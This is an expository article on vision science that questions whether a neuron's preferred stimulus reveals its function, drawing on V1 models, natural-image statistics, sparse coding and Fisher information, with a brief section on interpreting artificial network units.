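# Maximal response and typical function: the vision-science critique of reading a neuron by its preferred stimulus

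## How a neuron's preferred stimulus is found and what it is taken to show

A visual neuron's preferred stimulus is the image that makes it fire most, among those an experimenter has tried. Since the late 1950s neuroscientists have described cells this way, calling one a detector of vertical edges and another a face cell. Researchers who study artificial neural networks likewise label parts of a network by the inputs that activate them most. Researchers usually take the label to describe the cell's function as well, so that the cell is there to signal vertical edges, or faces. Several vision scientists have disputed that claim. The best known are Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who estimated in 2005 that about 85% of what the primary visual cortex does remained unexplained, and who argued that electrodes miss many of its cells.

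The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Cells in the retina, at the back of the eye, send their output to the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays it to V1. Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from V1 because physiologists have studied it longest and have the most explicit models of its cells.

### Receptive fields, firing rates and tuning curves

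Neurons transmit spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size, so the information lies in when and how often they occur. The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time over which they are counted. For example, eight spikes in 200 milliseconds is a rate of 40 per second. The rate cannot drop below zero, and it has an upper limit because a neuron needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike. The same image rarely produces the same count twice, so experimenters repeat each stimulus and average the counts.

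A cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual field in which light affects its firing. The effect varies within the patch. In an ON region, a bright spot raises the cell's firing rate and a dark spot lowers it. In an OFF region, the effects are reversed.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus. For example, an experimenter shows a bar of light at a range of angles, keeping everything else about it fixed, and records the neuron's firing rate at each angle. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if its response is strongest at one value or a narrow range of values and declines steadily as the stimulus moves away from it. The value at the peak of the curve is called the "preferred" one.

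Finding that value takes some searching. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel recalled that he had begun by developing a tungsten microelectrode, a wire fine enough to pick up the spikes of a single cell. In 1958 he and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of a cat, with the signal running to a loudspeaker, and showing it the small light and dark spots that Stephen Kuffler had used on the retina. The cortical cells did not respond. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain’s Visual Pathways to Light* puts the turning point four hours into a nine-hour session. They were changing a glass slide when the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to a faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot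 on the slide, and it fired when that line crossed its receptive field at a particular angle.

Physiologists then replaced spots with bars. As *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes in passing, they projected a light or dark bar onto a screen facing the animal, tested each eye in turn, and compared the responses to bars at various orientations within the receptive field. Later physiologists often used gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, because a grating has only a few properties to set: orientation, the spacing and position of the stripes, contrast, and speed of drift.

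### The standard model of V1

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted cells into simple and complex. As *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* summarises the criteria, a simple cell has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions that cancel out under diffuse light, and it sums light across them roughly linearly. Cells that did not meet these criteria were complex, and their responses depended much less on exactly where in the field the stimulus fell.

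Later modellers expressed the distinction mathematically. They represented the image as a list of pixel intensities *x* and gave the cell a matching list of weights *w*, its linear filter. The filter output, *w·x*, is the sum of each pixel's intensity multiplied by its weight. For a simple cell, the weights form an elongated strip of positive values with negative strips alongside. A bright bar lying along the positive strip gives a large sum. A bar turned ninety degrees from that position covers both positive and negative weights, so the sum falls to about zero, as it does for even illumination.

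The next step converts the sum into a firing rate, and since rates cannot be negative this step has to be nonlinear. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, use half-wave squaring for the simple cell: negative sums become zero and positive sums are squared, so that

r = max(0, *w·x*)².

A complex cell needs two filters with the same orientation, the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle against the stripes of the other. The model squares both outputs and adds them:

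r = (*w*₁*·x*)² + (*w*₂*·x*)².

As a grating of the right orientation and spacing slides along, one output varies as A cos φ and the other as A sin φ, where A grows with contrast and φ is the position of the stripes. The sum of their squares is therefore A² wherever the stripes lie. A dark bar also produces as large a response as a bright one.

Division comes last. In the normalisation model, which David Heeger proposed in 1992, the cell's squared filter output *d* is divided by a constant plus the summed output of a pool of neighbouring cells:

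r = *d* / (σ² + Σ*d*ⱼ).

If *d* is 9, σ² is 1 and the pool, including the cell itself, also sums to 9, the response is 9/10. Suppose a second bar now crosses the first, at an orientation that adds nothing to *d* but excites the neighbours and brings the pool to 29. The response drops to 9/30, though the cell's preferred bar is still there. Physiologists observe this effect, in which a stimulus that is ineffective on its own can reduce the response to an effective one. Division also makes responses level off at high contrast, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow together.

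*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) describes filtering and squaring as the "old" standard model, from about 1985. A newer model, it argues, must add more filters, gain controls for brightness, contrast and timing, slow adaptation to contrast, suppression from outside the classical receptive field, and a more realistic account of how cells generate spikes. Rust and Movshon concede that in 2005 nobody could fit all of these parts to a single cell.

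The preferred stimulus owes its importance to the simplest version of the model, in which a cell's response depends only on *w·x*. Among images of equal overall contrast, the one that drives such a cell hardest is the filter itself, up to a scale factor, so an experimenter who finds the optimum has found the weights. Together with the curve that converts filter output to rate, the weights determine the response to every other image. This no longer holds once the cell has two filters. A complex cell responds equally well to a family of gratings, and finding one optimal grating does not reveal the others. If the model includes division, the optimum also fails to show what lowers the response.

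### From the strongest response to a function

Written out, the reasoning from preferred stimulus to function looks like this:

1. Of the stimuli tried, the cell fires most for S.
2. A cell's strongest response marks what the cell signals.
3. So the cell's function is to signal S.

Recording can establish which stimulus a cell fires most for, but it is an assumption that the strongest response marks the signal. The best argument for this assumption comes from the British physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled the claim Jerome Lettvin and his associates had made ten years earlier, that each of five classes of cell in the frog's retina responded to its own specific pattern, and admitted that he had at first believed little of it.

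In 1972 Barlow set out a general theory, the neuron doctrine, in *Single Units and Sensation*. It consists of five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. He proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. In his account, each neuron has a trigger feature, a pattern that development and experience have matched it to. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the events that a word symbolises. The last dogma is that faster firing in these neurons means greater certainty that the trigger feature is present.

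That last dogma turns a loose association into a claim about evidence, and probability theory shows when it is true. Suppose a cell produces on average 10 spikes in some interval when S is present and 2 when it is absent, with counts scattered around those averages according to the Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for cortical cells. The ratio of the probability of counting *n* spikes with S to the probability of counting *n* without it is then

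(10/2)ⁿ · e^−(10−2) = 5ⁿ · e^−8.

Each extra spike multiplies the odds in favour of S by five. Five spikes leave the matter about even. Ten favour S by more than 3,000 to one. An observer who sees only this cell should grow more confident with every spike, just as Barlow proposed. (Silence is also informative on this arithmetic: a count of zero tells against S by nearly 3,000 to one.)

Parker and Newsome discuss recordings that Barlow and two colleagues made from ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, in the cat. Barlow's group counted spikes in 200-millisecond windows, some with a very weak flash of light and some without, and the two sets of counts overlapped. A rule that reported a flash whenever there was at least one spike would do so on nearly every trial, with or without a flash. A rule requiring nine spikes would detect only a few of the flashes but would hardly ever give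 a false alarm. Parker and Newsome remark that the spike count can be read as a confidence rating, like the score from one to five that a human observer gives for how sure they are of having seen something.

The linear filter provides a second argument for reading a neuron by its peak response. If images and weights are all scaled to length one, only the image that matches the filter exactly gives the maximum output of 1. Many different images give an output of 0.5, because they can differ in ways the filter does not detect. The stronger the response, the narrower the range of images that could have produced it, so a near-maximal response is the least ambiguous one a cell can give.

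Both arguments assume conditions that a V1 cell may not meet. The spike arithmetic treats "S absent" as a single state with a low average response. For a cell tuned to vertical bars, S is also absent when the bar leans by ten degrees, and that bar may drive the cell almost as hard as a vertical one. The geometrical argument requires equal contrast, since a high-contrast bar at slightly the wrong angle can produce the same response as a faint bar at the right one. Dividing the cell's response by its neighbours' activity removes some of this ambiguity, but not all. Barlow's last dogma was about the high-level neurons whose activity he took to correspond to perception, so applying it to V1, the first stage of the cortex, extends his claim.

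### Three senses of "function"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "function", which covers at least three things in this literature.

A preferred stimulus is taken to show, among other things, the cell's selectivity, meaning which stimuli it responds to and how strongly. Carandini and colleagues set a high standard for describing selectivity. They hold that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. A preferred stimulus identifies only what drives the cell most strongly, and a tuning curve adds how the response changes along one stimulus dimension.

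Another sense is information, meaning what an observer could infer about the world from the cell's firing. Barlow's confidence reading uses this sense. The inference depends not only on the cell but also on which stimuli are common, what the alternatives to S are, and what else the observer knows. The firing carries this information whether or not any other cell uses it.

The last sense is the cell's effect, meaning what its spikes do to the cells that receive them and eventually to perception and behaviour. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* argues most strongly for this sense, because it holds that a representation has to be a step in a causal chain, with its content encoded in the input to something that receives it. Similarly, for experiments, Parker and Newsome write that selectivity does not by itself establish a specific role in perception, and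 they list seven tests for a set of neurons that supposedly has one. Among these are that chance fluctuations in the neurons' firing should predict the animal's judgement when the stimulus stays the same, that stimulating the neurons should change what the animal perceives, and that removing them should cause at least a slight deficit.

A tuning curve that peaks at a vertical bar is direct evidence of the cell's selectivity. Drawing conclusions about the information the cell carries also requires assumptions about the stimuli it ordinarily receives, and drawing conclusions about its effect requires assumptions about the cells downstream. The three-line inference shifts from one of these senses to another at the word "signals". The vision scientist David Marr raised another objection in an imagined conversation at the end of his book *Vision*. He argued that describing what single cells do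 and how they influence one another leaves out the computational theory, the level of analysis concerned with what problem the system is solving.

### The optimum depends on the search

Every claim that a cell fires most for S applies only to the stimuli tried. If Hubel and Wiesel had used only spots, they would have concluded that the cell had no preferred stimulus. Adding stimuli to the set can only raise the best response or leave it unchanged, so the strongest recorded response is a lower bound on the strongest possible one. Searching by hand narrows the range further, because the experimenter usually fixes the best orientation before adjusting the length, then fixes the length before adjusting something else. This procedure can miss features that drive the cell only in combination.

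An experimenter cannot test every possible image. A patch of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, already allows 2¹⁰⁰ images, about 10³⁰. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) showed macaque monkeys between 7,500 and 15,000 different photographs per session. They then trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses and ran 1.2 million photographs through this "digital twin". They searched for the images that gave the weakest response as well as the strongest, and found many cells in V1 and in a later area, V4, with steady background firing that increased for one kind of feature and decreased for another. A search for the maximum alone would have missed the suppressing feature.

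Rust and Movshon still defend bars and gratings. The features of a photograph are correlated with one another, so when a photograph makes a cell fire, it is hard to tell which feature caused the response. They advise building models with artificial stimuli designed to test a specific hypothesis, then using natural scenes to check the result. They point out that bars, gratings and other synthetic stimuli revealed all the additions to the old standard model. This answers the charge that simple stimuli are useless for finding mechanisms, but it does not show that the bar a cell responds to most strongly is the image it would respond to most strongly.

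### Units in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. A researcher can interpret a unit in the manner of Hubel and Wiesel by running a large dataset through the network and collecting the inputs on which the unit is most active, its top-activating examples. The alternative is activation maximisation, which constructs an input instead of choosing one. Writing *a*(*x*) for the unit's activation on input *x*, it looks for

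*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*), subject to a limit on the size of *x*.

A preferred stimulus can be synthesised by a search that starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The image's contrast is limited, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation simply by increasing the contrast. Karantzas and colleagues applied this procedure to their digital twins, models that predict neurons' responses, to make what they call most exciting inputs for real neurons. The choice of method changes the answer, since top-activating examples come only from the dataset, while a synthesised image may look unlike any input the network normally receives. Calling a network unit a dog detector because dogs fill its top-activating examples repeats the inference from a neuron's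 preferred stimulus to its function. In a network, though, researchers can check that inference by recording every unit's response to every input, including weak responses, and by setting a unit's activation to zero (ablation) to measure the effect on the output.

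## How rarely natural scenes drive a neuron near its maximum

A cell's preferred stimulus is the one that drives its strongest response. Critics of the method argue that natural scenes hardly ever drive a cell that strongly, so describing its preferred stimulus leaves out most of what the cell ordinarily does. Measurements can show how often strong responses occur, but whether rare responses matter less than common ones depends on how other cells use them.

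### Maximal response and typical range

In a model, "maximal response" means the largest response any image could produce, which the modeller can calculate from the filter and the normalisation. In a recording, it means the largest average response to any image the experimenter showed, which is only a lower bound on the cell's true maximum.

A cell's typical range depends on the images it is tested with as well as on the cell itself. It can be defined by finding the cell's responses to a large sample of the images that the animal ordinarily sees, then taking the interval that contains the middle 95% of those responses. The 95% figure is only a convention, but it allows us to compare the top of the interval with the cell's maximum response.

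### 30,888 patches and a model neuron

*The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* (Iyer and Burge, 2019) made this comparison for simulated V1 cells. Iyer and Burge took 99 photographs around a university campus in Texas, showing grass, trees, streets, cars and buildings, and cut 312 non-overlapping patches at random from each. Every patch was 1.2 degrees of visual angle across, less than the width of a thumb at arm's length. The model cell's filter was a Gabor, a pattern of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and its orientation tuning matched that of the median V1 cell.

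The model computes what Iyer and Burge call the response drive:

drive = *r*ₘₐₓ · (*f·c*) / *N*.

Here *f* is the filter, *c* is the patch expressed as contrast, *N* is a normalisation factor and *r*ₘₐₓ is the maximum, which they set to 1. The drive is negative when the patch resembles the filter with light and dark reversed.

The choice of *N* matters a good deal. Any patch is a sum of gratings with different orientations, spacings and positions. Iyer and Burge's narrowband normalisation includes only the gratings that the filter lets through. It divides the filter's output by the output those gratings would produce if they all lined up perfectly with the filter, so the drive reaches 1 only when they do. In most natural patches only some line up, and the gratings' contributions partly cancel.

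With this normalisation, the drives followed a nearly Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 25% of the maximum. The middle 95% of patches therefore produced drives between about −0.49 and 0.49, or up to roughly half the maximum. A drive within 5% of the maximum is at least 0.95, which is 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. In a Gaussian distribution, a proportion of about 0.00007 lies above that point, or about one patch in 14,000. Iyer and Burge give the frequency as fewer than one natural stimulus in 10,000.

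On this estimate, only about two of the 30,888 patches would have come that close to the maximum, so the figure depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on a count. The curve is also least reliable near the maximum, because a Gaussian doesn't account for the upper limit on the drive.

The alternative, broadband normalisation, divides by all the contrast in the patch, whatever its orientation or spacing. If only a fifth of the patch's contrast matches what the filter passes, a narrowband drive of 0.5 becomes a broadband drive of 0.1. The drives then follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The heavier tails don't make near-maximal drives more common, because the standard deviation is about two and a half times smaller. A drive of 0.95 is more than nine standard deviations out, and the fitted curve predicts that less than one patch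 in a million would reach it.

Iyer and Burge also tried other filter shapes, orientations and positions of the stripes, and got similar results. When they added suppression from other orientations at the average strength found in V1, the standard deviation fell modestly. Near-maximal drive was rare in every version of the standard model they tried. They acknowledge that much of what physiologists know about V1 came from looking for each cell's strongest responses. They also note that an experimenter recording many cells at once cannot show each of them its preferred stimulus.

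### From drive to firing rate

These simulated cells convert drive to a firing rate by half-wave squaring, which pushes ordinary responses even further from the maximum. A drive of 0.95 produces 90% of the maximum rate, but a drive of 0.25, one standard deviation above the mean, produces only 6%. About 84% of patches fall below that level, and half of all patches have negative drives and produce no response. Only about one patch in 430 has a drive above 0.71, the level needed to exceed half the maximum rate.

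Squaring a Gaussian variable gives a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the non-zero rates of a simple cell should follow that distribution. A complex cell adds two squared outputs, which gives two degrees of freedom. The distribution is then exponential, so each fixed increase in rate makes a response rarer by the same factor.

Baddeley and colleagues had recorded such distributions in 1997 from cells in the cat's visual cortex during films of natural scenes. They described the rates as exponential, partly because theories of efficient coding led them to expect this. Iyer and Burge found that chi-square curves fitted the same data well, with one degree of freedom for some cells and two for others. The fit supports the model's general shape, but it cannot confirm the explanation based on cell type because Baddeley's group did not report which cells were simple and which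 were complex.

### Strong responses in recorded cells

In real cells, stimuli in the surround, the area outside the receptive field, can also suppress or facilitate responses, which affects how often the cells respond strongly. William Vinje and Jack Gallant (2000, 2002) reported that V1 cells in awake macaques became more selective when natural images covered the surround as well as the receptive field. Physiologists call such responses sparse, because most are close to zero and a few are large. Iyer and Burge's simulated surround had a weaker effect in the same direction, leaving the standard deviation almost unchanged but raising the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme values. Selectivity also differs between cells. In ferrets, David Tolhurst and colleagues (2009) found some V1 cells that responded to very few natural images and many that responded to a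 good share of them.

The largest of these data sets comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They gave cells in the upper layers of V1 a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires, then imaged the glow through a microscope. They recorded 1,225 cells in one macaque and 982 in another. While the animal kept its eyes on a small spot, a patch from a natural photograph appeared for one second over the cells' receptive fields. Each of the 2,250 images appeared three times.

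Tang and colleagues counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of the cell's peak, the largest average response it gave to any of the 2,250 images. On average, an image produced strong responses in 6.0 of the 1,225 cells in one monkey (0.49%) and 4.1 of the 982 in the other (0.42%). A cell responded strongly to an average of 11 images in the first monkey (0.49% of the set) and 9.3 in the second (0.41%).

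On this measure, the two average percentages must agree, apart from rounding, because both are the number of strong cell–image pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Tang and colleagues present the agreement as evidence that sparseness across cells matches sparseness across images, but the informative result is the percentage itself, which they describe as about ten times sparser than earlier estimates.

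That percentage depends on the size of the image set. For a cell with exponentially distributed rates, the largest of *n* responses is about ln *n* times the average rate, and about 1/√*n* of the responses are above half of that maximum. This fraction is about 10% for 100 images and about 2% for 2,250 images, or some 40 to 50 images per cell. Tang's cells responded strongly to about ten, so they were more selective than an exponential cell and somewhat more selective than a simple cell in Iyer and Burge's model, for which the same calculation gives a little under 1%.

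The imaging method may affect the figure in two ways. The protein's signal rises in proportion to firing between about 10 and 150 spikes per second, but it can miss weaker firing. The half-peak criterion largely avoids this problem, which is why Tang and colleagues chose it over the indices that other laboratories calculate from spike counts. They also identified cells by their responses, so a cell that stayed quiet for all 2,250 images would not appear in the count. Including such cells would make the average image's share of strongly active cells smaller still. (Electrodes have more trouble with quiet cells, since an experimenter finds a cell by its spikes.)

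Within the set, the strongest responses did have something in common. One cell fired most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye in a photograph, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that particular curve, a more complicated pattern than a bar.

### Sparse coding

A rare response can still be important. A fire alarm is silent nearly all the time, but its function is to sound when there is a fire. Rarer events also carry more information when they occur. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a one-in-two event carries 1 bit and a one-in-14,000 event carries nearly 14.

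Olshausen and Field themselves developed the best-known theory on which rare responses carry the message. In their 1996 work on sparse coding, they treated an image patch *x* as a sum of features φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity *a*ᵢ, and looked for features and activities that minimise

|*x* − Σ *a*ᵢφᵢ|² + λ Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty on activity, where *S* might be the absolute value and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty favours descriptions with a few strongly active features over those with many weak ones. When Olshausen and Field trained this system on natural images, the features resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Barlow similarly proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus with as few active neurons as possible.

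On this theory, a V1 cell should be strongly active when an image contains its feature and nearly silent for most images, which do not contain it. Such a code is plausible because spikes use energy, and Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons in any brain area can be substantially active at once. V1 also has at least 200 times as many cells as the thalamic input that feeds it, which allows each cell to specialise.

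A code this sparse could still identify images. Suppose each of 1,225 cells is either strongly active, with probability 0.5%, or not. Each cell then conveys about 0.045 bits per image. If the cells were independent and noise-free, the population would convey about 55 bits. Picking one image out of 2,250 takes about 11 bits. Real cells are correlated and noisy, so 55 bits is an upper bound, but it is about five times what the task requires.

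Tang and colleagues tested how much the neurons' strong responses helped identify which image a monkey had seen. For each image, they averaged the population's responses over two of its three presentations, then matched the response to the remaining presentation with the closest average. With all responses included, this identified the correct image for 54% of presentations in one monkey and 38% in the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28% and 21%. Removing the strongest 0.5% instead cut accuracy by about half, and removing the strongest 5% cut it almost to zero.

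This is good evidence that strong responses carry far more than their share of the information, but it does not show that the weaker ones carry little. To reach 99% of the full accuracy, Tang and colleagues had to include the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other. Their method also favours strong responses because it compares two patterns of activity by squaring the differences, so a few large responses can outweigh many small ones. Removing the top responses adds noise, because a response close to the cut-off may become zero on one presentation and keep its full value on the next. A different decoder might extract more information from the remaining responses.

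Sparse coding can justify describing a cell by the images that excite it strongly, but it gives no special importance to the single best image. In Tang's experiment, a response counts as strong if it is above half of the cell's peak or in the top 0.5% of all responses. The responses that Iyer and Burge found in fewer than one case in 10,000 are much rarer. The best image may be unrepresentative even of the images that excite the cell strongly.

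### How many spikes come from the strongest responses

An exponential distribution of rates makes it possible to calculate what the strongest moments contribute to a cell's output. Let the average rate be μ. The chance that the rate exceeds a threshold *t* is *p* = e^(−*t*/μ), so the threshold that picks out the top fraction *p* of moments is *t* = −μ ln *p*. The rate summed over the moments above the threshold is

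∫ₜ^∞ *r* (1/μ) e^(−*r*/μ) d*r* = (*t* + μ) e^(−*t*/μ) = μ *p* (1 − ln *p*).

Dividing by the average rate μ gives the share of the cell's spikes that occur in those moments, *p*(1 − ln *p*). This is 0.01 × (1 + 4.6), or 5.6%, for the top 1% of moments and 33% for the top 10%.

A simple cell that sets negative drives to zero and squares the rest concentrates its spikes more, as the same calculation with a Gaussian drive shows:

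| Strongest moments | Share of spikes, exponential rates | Share of spikes, Gaussian drive set to zero below 0 and squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 14% |
| 10% | 33% | 65% |
| 50% | 85% | 100% |

Under both distributions, the cell fires a disproportionate share of its spikes during its strongest responses, but the great majority occur outside the top 1%. Near-maximal responses, which make up one in 14,000 responses, account for almost none of the output. The critics are therefore right that explaining most of a V1 cell's spikes requires explaining its moderate responses, although the top 10% of responses contain enough spikes that a description of strong responses would cover a good part of the output.

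However, a count of spikes treats every spike as equally important, but a spike's importance depends on how the receiving cells respond. If a receiving cell has a high threshold, only strong responses affect it. Tang and colleagues assume this when they set the weaker responses to zero. If the cell instead adds up input from hundreds of cells, most of its input comes from moderate responses.

Other recordings give some support to each possibility. *Invariant visual object recognition* describes cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area where many cells respond to whole objects or faces. These cells fire at high rates to a few stimuli and at lower rates to more. Because so few stimuli produce high rates, an observer can read much of the information from a single cell's rate. In V1, Baudot, Levy and colleagues (2013) found in *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements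 evokes high precision* that a film of a natural scene produced lower firing rates than gratings did. The spikes were still precisely timed and reliable from one showing to the next, a result they replicated in 20 cells. A receiving cell that ignored everything below a high rate would therefore lose a dependable signal.

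## Why a neuron can be most informative away from its peak

Moderate responses supply most of a V1 cell's spikes. They are also the more useful ones when an observer has to tell two similar stimuli apart. Take a cell tuned to vertical bars whose average rate, in spikes per second, is

f(s) = 50 · e^(−s²/2σ²),

where *s* is the angle between the bar and vertical and σ, the width of the curve, is 20 degrees. An observer counts the cell's spikes for one second and must decide whether the bar was vertical or tilted by five degrees. The average counts are 50 and 48.5. Poisson counts with an average of 50 have a standard deviation of √50, about 7, so a difference of 1.5 disappears in the scatter. Now let the two bars lean by 26 and 31 degrees. The averages drop to 21.5 and 15.0, and the standard deviation to a little over 4. The cell fires less than half as fast as before, yet the observer does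 much better.

A neuron's tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a small tilt of the stimulus barely changes the firing rate there. The same tilt changes the rate much more on the flank, where the curve is steep.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how quickly the probabilities of a neuron's possible spike counts change as the stimulus changes slightly. The faster they change, the more precisely an observer can estimate the stimulus from a count.

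For Poisson spiking the formula follows in a few steps. If the bar turns by a small angle δ, the average count over one second changes by f′(s)·δ, where f′ is the slope of the tuning curve. The standard deviation of the count is √f(s). The change therefore equals one standard deviation when δ = √f(s) / |f′(s)|. Fisher information is one divided by the square of that angle:

I(s) = f′(s)² / f(s).

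The Fisher information I is in units of 1/degree² here, so 1/√I is a threshold in degrees. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the angle can have a standard deviation smaller than this threshold. Counting spikes for τ seconds instead of one multiplies I by τ.

For the bell-shaped curve the slope is −(s/σ²)·f(s), which gives

I(s) = (s²/σ⁴) · f(s).

The information is zero at the peak, grows with *s*² at first, and then shrinks as the firing rate falls toward zero. It is greatest where *s*² = 2σ², or *s* = √2 × 20 = 28 degrees. The cell's rate there is 50/e, about 18 spikes per second, and the information is 2 × 50/(e × 400) = 0.092 per square degree, which gives a threshold of 3.3 degrees. The tuning curve is steepest at 20 degrees, but the spike count becomes less variable as the rate falls, so the most informative angle is further out.

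That outward push depends on the cell being almost silent far from its preferred angle, and most cortical cells are not. They have a background rate, which adds variability without adding slope. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used average values from V1 recordings in which the background was 16% of the peak. Giving the example cell a background of 8 spikes per second, with its peak still at 50, changes the thresholds as follows:

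| Angle from preferred stimulus | Threshold, no background | Threshold, background of 8 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | none |
| 5° | 11.5° | 13.7° |
| 20° | 3.6° | 4.5° |
| 25° | 3.3° | 4.3° |
| 28° | 3.3° | 4.4° |
| 50° | 5.4° | 13.6° |

The best angle moves inward to 25 degrees, where the information is 0.053 per square degree. A higher background would move it towards 20 degrees, the steepest point, but never to the peak. The loss of information is greatest far out on the flank. At 50 degrees the cell without a background fires only about two spikes per second, but that response is fairly precise because it has so little noise.

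### What adaptation does to orientation judgements

People can discriminate orientations about 0.3 degrees apart, according to *Visual sensitivities and discriminations and their roles in aviation* (Regan, 1986), a report to the US Air Force. A single cell like the one above is much less precise, but information from independent cells adds up. About 120 independent copies of the cell without a background, each working at its best angle, would reach 0.3 degrees in one second. With the background, about 210 copies would be needed.

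An observer might instead judge orientation by the preferred angle of the most active cells. In 1985, David Regan and K. I. Beverley published an experiment testing this idea against the alternative that the observer compares the activity of several groups of cells. They used adaptation, in which a person looks at a grating for some time and cells tuned to that grating become less responsive. Adaptation should impair discrimination at the adapting orientation if the observer relies on the most active cells, but to either side of it if the observer relies on cells responding on the flanks of their tuning curves.

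After adapting to a vertical grating, people needed more contrast to detect vertical gratings, and this loss fell to half its size about 8 degrees from vertical. Discrimination became slightly better for vertical gratings but worse for gratings tilted by 10 to 20 degrees, which people could still detect almost as easily as before. Regan also reports the same pattern for stripe spacing, where adapting to 5 stripes per degree impaired detection at that spacing and discrimination at 12 per degree.

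Detection therefore seems to depend on cells near their peak, and fine discrimination on cells 10 to 20 degrees away from it. Those distances are plausible because a cell with a bell-shaped tuning curve is most useful for fine discrimination between σ and 1.41σ from its peak, depending on the background, so cells with a σ of roughly 7 to 20 degrees would produce them. Weakening the cells that peak at vertical should by itself leave vertical discrimination unharmed, though it does not obviously predict an improvement. Adaptation is also an imprecise tool, because it acts at several stages of visual processing and can shift a cell's tuning as well as weaken its responses.

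### Fine judgements of motion

Gopathy Purushothaman and David Bradley (2005) trained monkeys to discriminate between very similar directions of motion, and recorded from cells in area MT, also called V5, while the monkeys made the judgement. Most cells in this part of the visual cortex respond to the direction of motion. Krug, Curnow and Parker (2016) report in *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* that the monkeys' thresholds were 1 to 2 degrees and that very few of the cells came near that precision.

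Purushothaman and Bradley then calculated each cell's choice probability, which measures how well its firing predicts the animal's choice on trials where the stimulus favors neither answer. Across the population the relation was small but reliable, and stronger for the cells that discriminated better. The cells whose firing best predicted the choices preferred directions well away from the two the monkey was comparing. They concluded that the decision draws on a large, diffuse pool that includes weakly responding cells. Butts and Goldman cite Purushothaman and Bradley's estimate that matching the monkey's performance takes more than 20 cells.

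In this design, a cell's sensitivity to the task and how strongly it fires both depend on how its preferred direction lies relative to the stimulus, so the experiment cannot separate them. Krug and colleagues separated them using a cylinder of moving dots. Two macaques judged which way the cylinder was rotating, which depends on the depth difference between its front and back surfaces. On half the trials the dots moved in the recorded cell's preferred direction, and on the other half they moved along an axis 20 to 80 degrees away, which activated the cell much less. Choice probability varied with the cell's sensitivity to the depth difference, not with how strongly the stimulus activated it.

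Human observers show the same dependence on the task. In *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) asked people to judge whether dots were moving left or right (a coarse task), or 10 degrees to the left or right of straight up (a fine task). On some trials, a few extra dots drifted in another direction, too few to notice. This hidden motion biased people's answers, and the size of the bias showed how much weight the signals from that direction carried.

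In the coarse task, hidden motion had the most effect when it was close to left or right and the least when it was vertical. In the fine task, it had the most effect 30 to 60 degrees from the boundary between the two answers, more than the same amount of motion in either target direction would have had. The location of this maximum is only approximate, because three people took part in each task and the hidden directions were 30 degrees apart. But the contrast between the tasks is clear, though both used the same kind of stimulus. Cells preferring the target directions dominated the coarse judgement, while cells preferring directions well to the side dominated the fine one.

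### How noise moves the best-encoded stimulus

Fisher information applies to an observer who already knows roughly what the stimulus is and wants to refine the estimate. It depends only on the stimuli immediately next to the true one, so it doesn't account for the possibility that 18 spikes from the example cell could come from a bar leaning 28 degrees either way. Butts and Goldman showed that the peak can be the most informative place for an observer who starts with no idea of the orientation.

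They began from the entropy of the stimulus, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If 180 orientations are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 180, or 7.5 bits. A response that narrowed the possibilities to 45 equally likely orientations would leave 5.5 bits and so be worth 2. For a response *r*, this specific information is

i(r) = H(S) − H(S | r),

the entropy before the response minus the entropy after it. The stimulus-specific information of a stimulus *s* is the average worth of the responses that *s* evokes:

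SSI(s) = Σ p(r | s) · i(r), summed over all responses *r*.

The stimulus with the highest value is the cell's best-encoded stimulus.

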